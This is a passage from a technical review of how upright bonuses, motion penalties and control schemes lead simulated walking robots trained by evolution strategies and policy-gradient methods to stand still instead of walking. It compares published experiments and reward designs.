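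In *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes*, Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2022) describe the same behavior under NuEMT, a method built on OpenAI-ES that trains on both shortened and full-length episodes and transfers what it learns from the short to the long. Humanoid's bonus encouraged policies that stood on the same spot until the episode ended, which they call a local optimum, so they subtracted the 5-point bonus from every step during training. They cite earlier work for this observation, apparently that of Mania and colleagues, so it is unclear how independent the finding is. The software paper *EvoTorch* (2023) also cites Mania and colleagues, along with a 2020 paper by Toklu and colleagues, for the view that Humanoid's bonus harms exploration in this kind of search. The clearest independent evidence is the PyBullet experiment by Pagliuca and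 colleagues, in which most of the robots trained with OpenAI-ES froze in a pose.

Evolution strategies do not always get stuck when a bonus is present. Pagliuca and colleagues also trained MuJoCo robots, whose rewards included the bonus, with OpenAI-ES and three other evolution strategies: CMA-ES, xNES and sNES. The last three also adapt the shape of the noise as they go. On Hopper and Walker2D, every method averaged far more than a robot earns by standing:

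| Robot in MuJoCo | CMA-ES | xNES | sNES | OpenAI-ES | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,086 | 3,195 | 3,171 | 3,284 | about 1,000 |
| Walker2D | 3,216 | 3,256 | 2,987 | 5,087 | about 1,000 |
| Humanoid | (not run) | (not run) | 3,994 | 5,661 | about 5,000 |

Most of the Hoppers and Walkers must have been moving forward, but the Humanoid averages are harder to interpret. The sNES average is below what a motionless robot earns, so at least some of those robots fell early. The OpenAI-ES average is only slightly above that level, and with a bonus of 5, the score alone can't distinguish a robot that walks slowly from one that stands and leans a little. OpenAI's own Humanoids did reach a score of 6,000.

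OpenAI-ES caps the length of training episodes, which may have helped it avoid getting stuck standing. OpenAI introduced the cap to keep its processors busy and adjusts it during training, for example to twice the average number of steps. If most copies fall after 20 steps, a copy that stands is cut off after about 40 and earns a bonus of 40 points instead of 1,000. Early in training, when the search is most likely to come across standing, the cap therefore reduces the reward for it. The cap rises as more copies stay up, so the protection would not last.

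Evolved robots also exploit their tasks in ways unrelated to upright bonuses. In one PyBullet experiment, CMA-ES trained a four-legged robot to walk with a ball on its back. The robot let the ball slide into a hole made for its legs and carried it there. Training with a smaller ball produced a policy that balanced it properly.

### Whether evolution escapes local optima

Neuroevolution, the training of neural networks by evolutionary methods, covers several kinds of algorithm, and the evidence that it can escape local optima comes largely from kinds other than the evolution strategies discussed here. The reports above seem to conflict with the common claim that neuroevolution has this ability. *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?* (Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) lists it among neuroevolution's attractions. Zhang and colleagues credit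 evolution strategies with better exploration in the same paper that describes Humanoids standing on the spot.

OpenAI argued that its evolution strategy explored better than TRPO, citing Humanoids that learned to walk sideways or backwards, which it never observed with TRPO. Mania and colleagues saw similar variety with ARS, including Humanoids that hopped on one leg or moved in a swirl, but they found these gaits on the random seeds where training was slower. This variety shows that different runs end in different places, but not that any single run can leave a poor solution once it has found one. A search that often stops at local optima would also be expected to produce a different odd gait in each run.

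OpenAI also found that randomly changing a policy's parameters did not always vary its behavior enough. With the hopping and swimming robots, small parameter changes could alter the movements too smoothly for the copies to behave differently. OpenAI therefore restricted each motor command to ten fixed levels, so that a small parameter change either did nothing or made the torque jump. On some Atari games, the perturbed networks tended to choose the same action whatever was on the screen, so OpenAI normalized the signals inside the network to make the policy more sensitive to small changes in the image. Pagliuca and colleagues also used ten levels for motor commands in MuJoCo's Hopper but did not need them in PyBullet's. They suggest this was probably because they had adapted the reward function to evolution strategies.

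A genetic algorithm can build on a rare success because it keeps a population of separate policies, discards the low scorers, and makes mutated copies of the survivors. In the toy landscape with a noise width of 0.5, about 5.5% of the copies walk. A genetic algorithm that kept the best 5% of a large population would keep only walkers and produce the next generation from them. The evolution strategy averages the same copies and moves away from walking. With a width of 0.1, neither method would find a walker.

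Lehman and colleagues also note that a genetic algorithm could cross the gap in their landscape. But on the Humanoid task itself, their genetic algorithm worked only with mutations about a ninth as wide as the evolution strategy's noise, because larger mutations too rarely preserved or improved a policy. It kept the best 5% of 12,501 policies in each generation, so it could preserve an improvement found by chance, but each mutation explored a much smaller range of nearby policies.

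Nisioti and colleagues tested local optima directly in a maze. The reward increased as the robot got closer to a target, but a wall blocked the direct route, so the robot had to give up some reward to go around it. PPO got stuck at the wall. HyperNEAT, which evolves a small network that generates the robot controller's weights, reached the target. A single mutation can change many of these weights at once, and Nisioti and colleagues attribute HyperNEAT's success to the resulting large jumps in behavior. HyperNEAT failed when they replaced the simple rolling robot with a four-legged ant, and also in a larger maze with several traps. The comparison uses repeated trials of one trained policy per method, so it is weak evidence for a general difference. It also isn't evidence about ARS or OpenAI-ES, which add small, unstructured noise to each weight.

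MAP-Elites, the method that explored the whole maze, deliberately preserves diversity. It divides possible behaviors into cells, here according to where the robot ended up, and keeps the best policy found in each cell. A policy that reaches a new part of the maze therefore survives even if its reward is low. If the method grouped walkers by distance travelled, it would keep one that stumbled forward two metres and fell, because that walker would not have to compete with those that stood still. In *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Conti, Madhavan and colleagues added a search for novel behavior to evolution strategies because many tasks have deceptive rewards with local optima, and it was not known how to make an evolution strategy explore such tasks deliberately.

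Keeping a population does not by itself provide that diversity. Population-based training runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the weaker ones with modified copies of the stronger ones. *Bayesian Generational Population-Based Training* (2022) reports that such methods often produced Hoppers that stood still and collected the survival reward. Giving the learners more time between replacements early in training reduced the problem. At that stage, a Hopper that has just learned to stand is likely to outscore one that still falls while learning to hop, so frequent replacement tends to favor standing.

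## Why policy gradients often need the bonus, and when they stand still too

Policy-gradient methods score individual actions instead of whole episodes, so they can in principle reinforce a step while discouraging a movement that caused a fall. They also add noise to every motor command, which makes a frozen pose hard to hold. This helps explain why the upright bonus is often useful to these methods. Even so, researchers have reported walkers learning to stand still under several of them.

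### Scoring single actions

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most common form of the update:

gradient = average over time steps of [ ∇ log π(a|s) · A(s, a) ]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy issues the motor command a in state s, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that command more likely. A(s, a) is the advantage, which measures how much better the command turned out than the policy's average behavior in that state. The update makes commands with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

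For walking robots, the network usually outputs an average command μ for each motor, and the program draws the actual command a from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The direction for μ is then (a − μ)/σ², so if a torque slightly above μ worked well, μ increases. The evolution strategy's update has the same form, since it multiplies each perturbation by the resulting return. In a policy gradient, however, the perturbation affects one command at one moment, and the multiplier estimates that command's effect on the return.

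The advantage is the difference between two expected returns:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the discounted return the robot can expect if it issues command a and then follows its current policy. (In the proof about shaping, Q referred to the best possible policy instead.) V(s) is what it can expect from state s before it has chosen a command. A second neural network learns to estimate V, and the program uses it to compute a prediction error for every step:

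δ = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

The error is positive if the reward r and the new state s′ were together better than expected. PPO estimates the advantage by adding up the errors from that step onward, with shrinking weights:

A at step t = δ(t) + γλ·δ(t+1) + (γλ)²·δ(t+2) + …

On the MuJoCo robots, Schulman and colleagues set γ to 0.99 and λ to 0.95. An unexpected fall therefore counts about half as much against a command issued 11 steps earlier as against the command issued just before the fall. For Hopper, 11 steps take less than a tenth of a second.

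PPO makes ten passes over each batch of experience in that setup, so the policy drifts away from the one that collected the data. To limit the drift, let ρ be the new probability of a command divided by its old probability. PPO maximizes the average of

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)·A )

where "clip" keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a good command has become 20% more likely, or a bad one 20% less likely, moving it further gains nothing until the robot has collected new data. On seven MuJoCo tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1, this version averaged 0.82. Without any limit the average was −0.39, because HalfCheetah ended up worse than it had started. Such a limit is useful when there is an upright bonus, since a fall can produce a much larger advantage, in absolute size, than any ordinary step.

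### Where the bonus goes

An accurate value function V includes the bonus that the robot is expected to collect. If a robot never falls, earns a bonus of 1 per step and has a discount factor of 0.99, its V includes 100 points of future bonus. The bonus then contributes 1 + 0.99 × 100 − 100 = 0 to the prediction error of another upright step. If the robot unexpectedly falls, it contributes 0 − 100 = −100.

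An untrained robot falls often, so its V is lower and surviving a step is a pleasant surprise. Suppose that it has the same probability of falling at every step, gets no bonus on the step when it falls, and faces no time limit. The bonus then contributes the following amounts:

| Average steps before a fall | Future bonus included in V | Error on a step that stays up | Error on a step that ends in a fall |
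|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | +0.84 | −16 |
| 200 | 67 | +0.33 | −67 |
| 1,000 | 91 | +0.09 | −91 |
| Never falls | 100 | 0 | −100 |

As the robot improves, the reward for staying upright another step shrinks, leaving a large but rare penalty for commands that lead to a fall.

In practice the negative error comes before the fall, because V also depends on posture. Suppose a balanced robot can expect 90 points of future bonus and a badly tilted one can expect 40. A command that tips the robot from the first posture into the second gets an error of 1 + 0.99 × 40 − 90, or about −49. A command that rescues it gets about +50. These errors directly train the policy to balance. Without the bonus (or an explicit penalty for falling), the only such signal would be the loss of future progress reward, and an untrained robot can expect hardly any progress reward.

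Subtracting V reduces the noise in the update without changing its average direction, so a policy can still settle on standing. The probabilities of all possible commands in a state sum to 1 however the parameters change, so any quantity that depends only on the state, such as V, cancels out of the average update.

The trade-off between progress and falling therefore remains. In a policy that stands securely, a command that makes the robot lean into a step might earn 1.5 points of progress at once but raise the chance of a fall. With a bonus of 1, a fall loses about 100 points, so the lean has a positive advantage only if it adds less than 1.5 percentage points to the risk. With a bonus of 5, the limit is 0.3 percentage points. These limits match the discounted thresholds in the earlier table, one fall in 66 steps and one in 330. A policy gradient can learn to walk from a standing policy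 if it finds leans that stay under the limit. It can improve the lean and the recovery separately, whereas an evolution strategy has to find a whole set of parameters that does both.

A large bonus may cause a further problem if the value estimates are poor. With a bonus of 5, standing is worth about 500 points, so a 1% error in the estimated value of the next state is 5 points, more than three times the progress reward in this example. With a bonus of 1, the same relative error is 1 point. Nobody seems to have measured this effect on standing, but it is another reason to expect that a bonus can be too large even for a method that subtracts a value estimate.

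Milano and Nolfi (2022), in *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods*, tested a related benefit of the advantage. In a simulated volleyball game, a beginner's score depends mostly on where the ball goes at the start of an episode. PPO learned the game quickly and OpenAI-ES failed. When Milano and Nolfi followed every serve with its mirror image in the next episode, which evened out the luck, OpenAI-ES learned it too. They conclude that the advantage filters out differences in reward that the agent did not cause. The constant part of the bonus is such a difference, although their experiment did not include a bonus of this kind.

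### Balancing under noise

The noise in PPO's commands can be large. For robots in Roboschool, the forerunner of PyBullet's walkers, Schulman and colleagues gradually lowered the noise's standard deviation from about 0.5 to 0.2, on a scale where 1 is a motor's full strength. Milano and Nolfi's PPO policies started with a standard deviation close to 1.

When the action noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a motor that should stay at rest gets a command beyond half strength on almost a third of all steps. No fixed set of commands will keep a two-legged robot upright for long with that much noise. The policy has to detect tipping and correct it repeatedly, from many slightly different postures. This is harder than locking the joints, and the bonus rewards each partial success. It is also probably closer to walking, which requires a robot to recover its balance at every step. An evolution strategy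 can collect the same bonus with a rigid pose, without learning to balance this way.

Without the bonus, toppling forward is again the easiest way for an untrained, noisy policy to earn reward. Milano and Nolfi report that Hoppers and Walkers trained with PPO and no bonus simply fell after a few steps (the next section describes the full comparison). They say the difference between the methods is "probably" due to how random the policies are and how well each method explores. In their view, the randomness makes the task harder, so the bonus helps more.

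In the Atari games Centipede and Breakout, OpenAI-ES similarly learned to move the player to one spot and keep it there. PPO's noise kept moving the player out of position, so PPO had to learn to play from different places. OpenAI-ES scored higher in Centipede, where staying put was better than the alternatives, but PPO scored higher in Breakout, where staying put was a local optimum. Noise can therefore rule out a simple solution even when it is a good one.

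Adding PPO's noise to evolution strategies to keep walkers from standing still can hurt performance. Milano and Nolfi found that it made OpenAI-ES perform significantly worse on PyBullet's Hopper, Walker2D and Humanoid. Much weaker noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, improved performance on Hopper and Humanoid and made no significant difference on Walker2D. OpenAI-ES has to estimate which parameter changes caused a better score, and large random commands make that score less reliable.

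Action noise can also cancel the bonus. In Gymnasium, Ant's reward drops by half a point for each unit of squared torque, so noise of 0.5 on its eight joints subtracts roughly 1 point a step, the size of the bonus. An Ant with that much noise gains almost nothing by staying in place. Noise of 0.2 subtracts only 0.16 points a step.

That protection fades during training because PPO can reduce its noise while the robot stands, and with little noise a fixed pose becomes possible again. The pressure to learn active balance is strongest at the start, before PPO has learned any other useful behavior.

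### Deterministic policies on Hopper and Walker2D

Some methods learn from individual actions but train a deterministic policy, so they have the credit assignment of a policy gradient without a policy that jitters by design. TD3 is one of them, and DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient) is its predecessor. Both learn to estimate Q from stored experience and then change the policy so that its command moves in the direction in which Q rises:

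gradient = average over states of [ slope of Q with respect to the command · slope of the command with respect to the parameters ]

TD3 and DDPG add noise while collecting experience, but the policy they improve is deterministic. For TD3, Reda and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Mania and colleagues described the local optima created by the bonus as a problem of training deterministic policies, which would suggest that TD3 and DDPG are vulnerable too.

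Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) identified the problem in DDPG before the ARS paper appeared. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, they noted that a Hopper can reach a local optimum by surviving all 1,000 steps and collecting about 1,000 points of bonus, and that DDPG "does exactly this". They attributed this to exploratory noise, which often makes an unstable robot fall. Many of the stored attempts at something new therefore end in failure, and DDPG has trouble learning accurate Q-values.

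Their averages over five runs fit this account only partly:

| Robot | DDPG | TRPO | PPO | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,632 (607 to 2,370) | 2,965 (2,854 to 3,076) | 2,715 (2,589 to 2,847) | about 1,000 |
| Walker2D | 1,582 (901 to 2,174) | 3,072 (2,957 to 3,183) | 2,926 (2,514 to 3,361) | about 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 (3,664 to 6,574) | 1,255 (999 to 1,464) | 3,043 (1,920 to 4,165) | about 0 |

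The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. DDPG's Hoppers averaged well above 1,000, so they can't all have stood still for the whole episode. The wide interval would fit a mixture of runs that hopped, stood and fell. With three other versions of the value network, the same DDPG code averaged between 843 and 971 on Hopper, which is near the score for standing but could also come from robots that hopped and fell. The contrast is clearer on HalfCheetah, which has no bonus and doesn't end the episode when the robot falls. DDPG beat both other methods there.

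Henderson and colleagues conclude that researchers should show videos as well as returns. They found another misleading score in Swimmer, a robot in a water-like fluid that can earn about 130 points by curling up and flailing, so a learning curve that levels off at 130 looks like success.

*Collaborative Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also reports a score of exactly 1,000. TD3 solved Hopper with a discount factor of 0.99, but without discounting its reward had a ceiling of 1,000. The paper attributes this ceiling to variance in the computed return. Standing still would also score 1,000, and the earlier arithmetic showed that standing compares much better with a short walk when there is no discounting. The score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

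The most direct test of the bonus is the Walker2D experiment by Reda and colleagues, who trained robots with TD3. The robots tended to fall forwards with a bonus of 0, did best by far with a bonus of 1, and merely balanced with a bonus of 5. The researchers ran each setting with the same ten random seeds and left the bonus out of every policy's score.

The test had to exclude the bonus. A Walker2D that stood for a whole episode with a bonus of 5 would score about 5,000. In another of their experiments, ordinary TD3 policies with the default bonus averaged 2,459 on this robot, so the motionless robots would have scored about twice as high as the walkers on the training reward. Without the bonus, the motionless robots score about zero.

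The experiment shows that the same learner can fail in opposite ways on the same robot, depending on one number in the reward. It does not show where walking turns into standing, because Reda and colleagues tried no values between 1 and 5. It also does not show what PPO would do at 5. PPO's noise would make balancing harder, but the hidden penalty for a fall would be just as large.

### Commanding joint angles

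In the standard benchmarks, the policy sets torques. Many legged robots instead use a policy that sets a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller turns the target into a torque:

torque = −k₁ · (angle − target angle) − k₂ · joint speed

The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint toward its target, and the second acts like a damper that slows the joint. The constants k₁ and k₂ set their strengths. If something bends the robot's knee, the torque automatically increases to straighten it.

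A policy can therefore keep a robot standing by sending the same six or eight numbers at every step, without using the robot's sensors. Adjusting only the last few parameters of a network is enough to produce this constant output. A constant torque has no such restoring effect, because it stays the same while a bending knee puts more load on the joint.

Reda and colleagues found that TD3 was more prone to local optima with joint-angle commands than with torques. They explain that a policy can fairly easily learn constant target angles that hold a standing posture, which the bonus then rewards. The problem was worst for Walker2D. To avoid it, they first trained Walker2D from more varied starting poses and doubled the exploration noise for the other robots. Joint-angle policies often learned faster than torque policies at first but could end with lower rewards. Both results make sense if standing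 is an early and easy source of reward.

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) describe the same property as an advantage in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*. They trained ANYmal, a dog-sized robot with four legs and 12 motors, in simulation and then ran the policies on the real machine. They write that a policy that commands joint positions "starts as a standing controller", whereas one that commands torques begins with many falls. Their controller applied 50 newton-metres per radian of error, so a joint six degrees from its target was pushed back with about 5 newton-metres. Starting upright lets the learner try small movements without immediately falling, so it gets useful experience from the first episode, but it also starts very close to the local optimum of standing still.

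The springs probably weaken the protection that action noise gives PPO. A joint moves only part of the way to each random target before it gets another, so some of the noise averages out before it can topple the robot. This may be one reason stochastic policies can stand still on legged robots, where joint-angle control is common, although none of these experiments isolated the effect.

Muscles can also hold a body up under a constant command. In *Constant baseline solution ~60 reward*, a post on the AIcrowd forum, a competitor describes setting a simulated body's 22 muscle activations by hand, most of them to 0.1. The body stood for a while and earned about 60 points, while a rougher version of the same settings earned about 10. The competitor spent an hour finding the better settings and tuned one activation to six decimal places, 0.886927. The competitor used no learning algorithm, so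 the post shows that a constant standing command existed, not that training would find it. The fine tuning suggests that such a command was much harder to find than a standing pose for a robot with position-controlled joints.

### Motion costs that reward stillness

A robot can learn to stand still without any upright bonus if the penalty for moving is too large. Suppose a robot should walk at speed u, loses k points per time step for each metre per second of error, and incurs a motion penalty that is m points per time step higher when walking than when standing. Each time step, a motionless robot loses k·u points for its speed error, while a robot walking at exactly u loses m points for the extra motion. If m is larger than k·u, standing is the best policy.

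If the penalty on motion is too large, standing still scores higher than any gait, so even a perfect search would end there. This is worse than the effect of the upright bonus, which leaves a stable gait scoring higher than standing. A moderate penalty can still make standing a local optimum, because a clumsy early gait wastes a lot of energy and may score below standing, even though a polished gait would score above it.

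Hwangbo and colleagues ran into this problem while training ANYmal with TRPO, a policy-gradient method with a random policy. The robot moved unnaturally when the penalty on torque and joint speed was low, and stood still when it was high, because standing was "already a good local minimum". They therefore started the motion costs at 30% of their final weight and raised them during training, while keeping the cost for missing the commanded speed at full strength. They chose the starting level to prevent an early tendency to stand still.

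The commands may have made standing still more attractive. During training, the commanded forward speed was drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 metre per second, so a robot that never moved would miss it by only 0.5 metres per second on average, and would almost match commands near zero.

Walkers trained with PPO can also learn to stand still. Yu, Turk and Liu (2018), in *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, trained simulated characters with an upright bonus and an unusually high penalty on torque. When they used ordinary PPO on a biped and a humanoid, the characters typically learned either to fall slowly or to stand still. The biped learned to walk with ordinary PPO after they cut the torque penalty to a quarter of its original value, but its gait was jerky and used about three times as much torque as their best gait.

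Their published weights show why the penalty mattered so much. At each step, the walking biped received a bonus of 4 points and lost 3 points for each metre per second of difference between its speed and the target of 1 metre per second. The table gives the reward per step, assuming that a walker moves at exactly the target speed, holds its body straight, and uses the average torque that Yu and colleagues measured. Standing would earn slightly less than shown because it takes some torque.

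| Behavior | Torque weight 0.4 | Torque weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Jerky gait found by ordinary PPO | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Smooth gait found with their full method | 3.2 | 3.8 |

At the lower weight, even a jerky gait earns more than three times as much as standing. At the higher weight, it earns only 0.6 points more than standing, and a slightly clumsier gait, or one that falls, could easily earn less. The smooth gait is well worth learning at both weights, but a learner has to go through worse gaits to reach it. Yu and colleagues solved this problem by using simulated forces to hold the character up and push it forward, then gradually removing them.

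The same weights may explain the slow falls. In the running task, the biped's bonus was 7 and the target speed rose by 2 metres per second every second until it reached 5. A character that stayed in one place would gain reward until the target passed 2.3 metres per second, after about 1.2 seconds. After that, the penalty for missing the target would exceed the bonus by up to 8 points a step. A character that could not run would therefore do best to stay up for a little over a second and then fall. Yu and colleagues don't say which tasks produced falls and which produced standing, so this is a guess.

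Weak motors can have a similar effect to penalizing motor use. Reda and colleagues describe experiments in which Farzad Abdolhosseini trained PPO walkers with torque limits between 60% and 160% of the default. As the limits fell, the walkers were more likely to get stuck in a local optimum, and below a certain level they failed to walk at all.

Designers often avoid the problem by making energy penalties very small. Yu and colleagues noted this in 2018, and *ECO* (2026), a paper on humanoid walking, also reports that penalties are usually kept weak to avoid disrupting the main task, so they do little to reduce excessive torque. The weights are also hard to choose because they have no clear physical meaning.

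Standing still can distort a robot's evaluation as well as its training. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air--Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) compares energy use only between episodes with the same number of steps climbed, because a policy that climbed less would otherwise look efficient. In these comparisons, raising the energy weight from 0 to 8 reduced the energy used to climb one step from 740 to 505 joules. All five runs started from a policy already trained without an energy penalty, so they had a working skill before the penalty was introduced.

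### Recent legged robots

Current reward functions for legged robots contain many penalties that a motionless robot avoids. *MPC-Injection* (2026) penalizes a four-legged robot for sideways speed, body rotation, joint acceleration, changes in the motor command, slipping feet and hard landings. A robot that stands level and still incurs none of these penalties, while one that falls loses 10 points for ending the episode. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) has similar penalties for joint acceleration, changing commands and sliding feet, but it also rewards the robot for how long its feet stay in the air, which favors stepping. It trains legged robots with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which learns from stored experience, as TD3 does, but keeps its policy random. In both papers, the reward for following a speed command has to outweigh the penalties for moving. The penalties alone don't show that any of the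 robots stood still.

An upright bonus can appear under another name. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated muscle-driven body gets a reward of 1 − f at each step, where f stands for costs such as effort. The constant 1 acts as the bonus. To see how strongly it worked, the experimenters trained a second agent for survival alone. That agent survived no more often than the first, 68.3% against 69.1%, and used more muscle effort. The constant was therefore already enough to bring survival to about the highest rate this training setup could reach.

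Another substitute for an upright bonus is a floor under the reward. *Learning a Vision-Based Footstep Planner for Hierarchical Walking Control* (2025) sets the total reward to zero whenever the penalties exceed the positive terms, to keep large penalties from destabilizing learning. The floor also means that a struggling robot never gains by falling early to escape further losses, which is one of the problems an upright bonus is meant to prevent. But standing still can't earn less than zero either, however badly the robot misses its target speed.

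*Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) describes stopping as a failure. Its robot has to follow a speed command and avoid ending the episode. A policy trained from scratch on the hardest courses, which have stepping stones or narrow beams, usually stops before the obstacle because stopping avoids a fall. With the basic reward, it never overcomes this "timidity". A common remedy is to reward the robot for reaching a position, but this robot doesn't track its position, so the paper adds a bonus for keeping its forward speed close to the command.

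Unlike a Humanoid that stands for a thousand steps, the robot stops where the next step is most dangerous. The advantage calculation predicts this for a learner that scores actions state by state. On flat ground, a step adds little risk and the progress is worth it, but at the edge of a beam, the expected loss from a fall is larger than the reward for moving on.

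## What happens when the reward functions are swapped between algorithms

Pagliuca and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether evolution strategies and policy gradients need different rewards. They trained PyBullet's five robots with both OpenAI-ES and PPO on the simulator's standard rewards, redesigned the rewards until OpenAI-ES produced good walkers, and then trained PPO on the redesigned rewards. They ran each combination of robot, method and reward ten times, for 50 million time steps per run. Milano and Nolfi, two of those researchers, later compared four training methods with and without the upright bonus.

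### High scores from robots that barely move

With the standard rewards, OpenAI-ES scored higher than PPO on Hopper, Walker2D, HalfCheetah and Ant, while PPO scored higher on Humanoid. But Pagliuca and colleagues found that the robots trained with PPO travelled much farther toward the target. In most runs with the first four robots, OpenAI-ES had found a posture that the robot could hold without moving.

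The Humanoids trained with OpenAI-ES failed differently. They moved about on the spot, which delayed their fall for as long as possible. The search had apparently not found a pose that a Humanoid could hold, so these robots collected only part of the bonus.

A walking robot can score less than a motionless one if it falls early or loses more to motion penalties than it gains from progress, as the earlier arithmetic showed. HalfCheetah's episodes do not end when it falls, so its PPO runs must have lost points to motion penalties or to time spent off balance. Pagliuca and colleagues do not report how long the episodes lasted, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

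### Rewards redesigned for an evolution strategy

Pagliuca and colleagues began their redesign with the progress reward alone. That worked well for Hopper and Walker2D, which cannot tip sideways. It also worked for HalfCheetah, except in some runs where the robot did not use all its joints properly. After they subtracted 0.1 points for every joint at its limit, all ten runs produced an effective gait.

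The progress reward and the joint-limit penalty were not enough to train Ant reliably. Some runs went well, but in others the robot slid forward and fell, or stood still even without an upright bonus. The joint-limit penalty may have contributed to the standing still, since a clumsy Ant with all eight joints at their limits loses 0.8 points a step, while a motionless one can avoid the penalty.

The solution was to add a bonus of 0.01 points a step and a stall cost with a weight of 0.01, compared with the standard weights of 1 and 0.1. Over a full episode, the new bonus adds up to only 10 points. If a robot earns a net 1.5 points of progress a step, the break-even point for walking falls from 400 steps to about 7. The bonus still favors a robot that stays up over one that falls when neither makes progress, but almost any walk now scores better than standing. Pagliuca and colleagues introduced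 the bonus and the stall cost together, so it is unclear which helped.

The same four terms failed on Humanoid because of the jumping described earlier, in which the robot used its joint limits to launch itself. A tiny bonus does little to discourage this, because a Humanoid that shot forward at 3 metres per second for 50 steps would earn 150 points before it fell and give up less than 10 points of future bonus. Pagliuca and colleagues suppressed the jumping with a penalty for pushing joints past their limits. They then raised the bonus to 0.75, so that an early fall lost the robot up to 750 points, and found that this helped produce gaits with less risk of falling. Finally, they subtracted 0.1 points for each radian between the robot's heading and the target's direction, which helped it learn to turn. Most runs with this reward produced fairly good walkers.

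| Term in the redesigned rewards | Hopper, Walker2D | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each joint at its limit | none | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Upright bonus | none | none | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Stall cost | none | none | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Pushing joints past their limits | none | none | none | penalty |
| Heading away from the target, per radian | none | none | none | −0.1 |

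None of these rewards includes the standard electricity cost or the 1-point penalty for falling.

### PPO on the redesigned rewards

PPO did much worse on the redesigned rewards than on the standard ones for every robot except Humanoid. On Hopper and Walker2D, it never started to improve. On HalfCheetah and Ant, it improved at first, but both the reward and the distance fell as training went on.

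| Robot | Upright bonus, standard | Upright bonus, redesigned | OpenAI-ES, standard rewards | OpenAI-ES, redesigned rewards | PPO, redesigned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | 0 | Mostly stands still | Travels well | Never improves |
| Walker2D | 1 | 0 | Mostly stands still | Travels well | Never improves |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 0 | Mostly stands still | Travels well | Improves, then declines |
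| Ant | 1 | 0.01 | Mostly stands still | Travels well | Improves, then declines |
| Humanoid | 2 | 0.75 | Moves on the spot | Travels well in most runs | Avoids the poor results seen on the other robots |

Pagliuca and colleagues conclude that PPO needs a bonus about as large as the standard one, both to start improving and to keep its learning from degenerating. Humanoid fits this conclusion well, because it is the only robot whose redesigned reward still had a large bonus and the only one on which PPO still worked with the redesigned reward.

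However, the redesign also removed most of the motion penalties, which Pagliuca and colleagues say help PPO too. PPO learned poorly on HalfCheetah even though a fall does not end the trial there, so the bonus is not needed to make longer episodes worth more. The missing motion penalties may have contributed more to this result than the missing bonus. No run removed one and kept the other, so the swap shows that PPO and OpenAI-ES do well on different reward functions but does not isolate the effect of the bonus.

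Pagliuca and colleagues' MuJoCo results suggest that the upright bonus alone is not enough to make walkers trained with OpenAI-ES stand still. MuJoCo's Hopper and Walker2D also get a bonus of 1 point a step, and the group trained them for the same 50 million steps. The scores reported earlier were too high for most of these walkers to have been standing still.

The same method with the same bonus produced moving robots in MuJoCo and mostly motionless ones in PyBullet, probably in part because the simulators penalize motion differently. MuJoCo's Walker2D loses only 0.006 points a step at full torque on all six joints. In PyBullet, the electricity penalty can cancel the whole bonus, which makes an early, wasteful gait score much worse relative to standing. The robots and the physics also differ, so this evidence is only suggestive.

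### Four methods with and without the bonus

Milano and Nolfi trained robots with OpenAI-ES, PPO, TD3 and SAC, using one reward function that rewarded staying upright and one that did not. The robots were PyBullet's Hopper and Walker2D, plus BipedalWalkerHardcore, a two-legged robot on an obstacle course. They ran each combination ten times, took the best policy from each run, and measured the average distance the robot travelled over five episodes, so a motionless robot could not look successful.

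| Method | Hopper and Walker2D without the bonus | Effect of adding the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-ES | Learns to walk | Stands still |
| PPO | Falls after a few steps | Travels farther |
| TD3 | Fails on Walker2D and in some Hopper runs | Travels farther |
| SAC | Learns to walk in most runs | Little change on average, less variation between runs |

Milano and Nolfi infer from the narrower spread in the SAC results that the bonus helped the runs that would have failed without it and held back the others. This is plausible, but the runs with and without the bonus were separate, so we can't know how a particular run would have turned out under the other reward.

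Milano and Nolfi conclude that, as a general rule, the bonus helps in settings where agents fail to learn to walk from distance alone and does harm in the others. Their preprint misstates this rule by describing the agents as "unable" to walk without the bonus both when it helps and when it harms. The journal version corrects the mistake, and the individual results agree with the correction.

Half of this rule is almost unavoidable, because a robot that falls after a few steps can hardly travel less far, so adding the bonus can only help or make no difference. The other half is more informative, because OpenAI-ES could walk without the bonus and stopped walking when it was added. SAC fits the rule less well, since it mostly walked without the bonus and its average barely changed with it.

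On BipedalWalkerHardcore, all four methods learned to walk without the incentive and travelled less far with it. It is doubtful that this robot's incentive was an upright bonus in the sense used here, so the result may not show that such a bonus can hurt even PPO. Milano and Nolfi call it a bonus for staying upright, but Farama Foundation's *Bipedal Walker* documentation mentions no constant reward per step. It lists a reward for moving forward that totals a little over 300 points for the whole track, a 100-point penalty for falling, and a small penalty for torque. *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses a version of the same environment, also lists a "stability reward" for keeping the robot's body steady while it walks.

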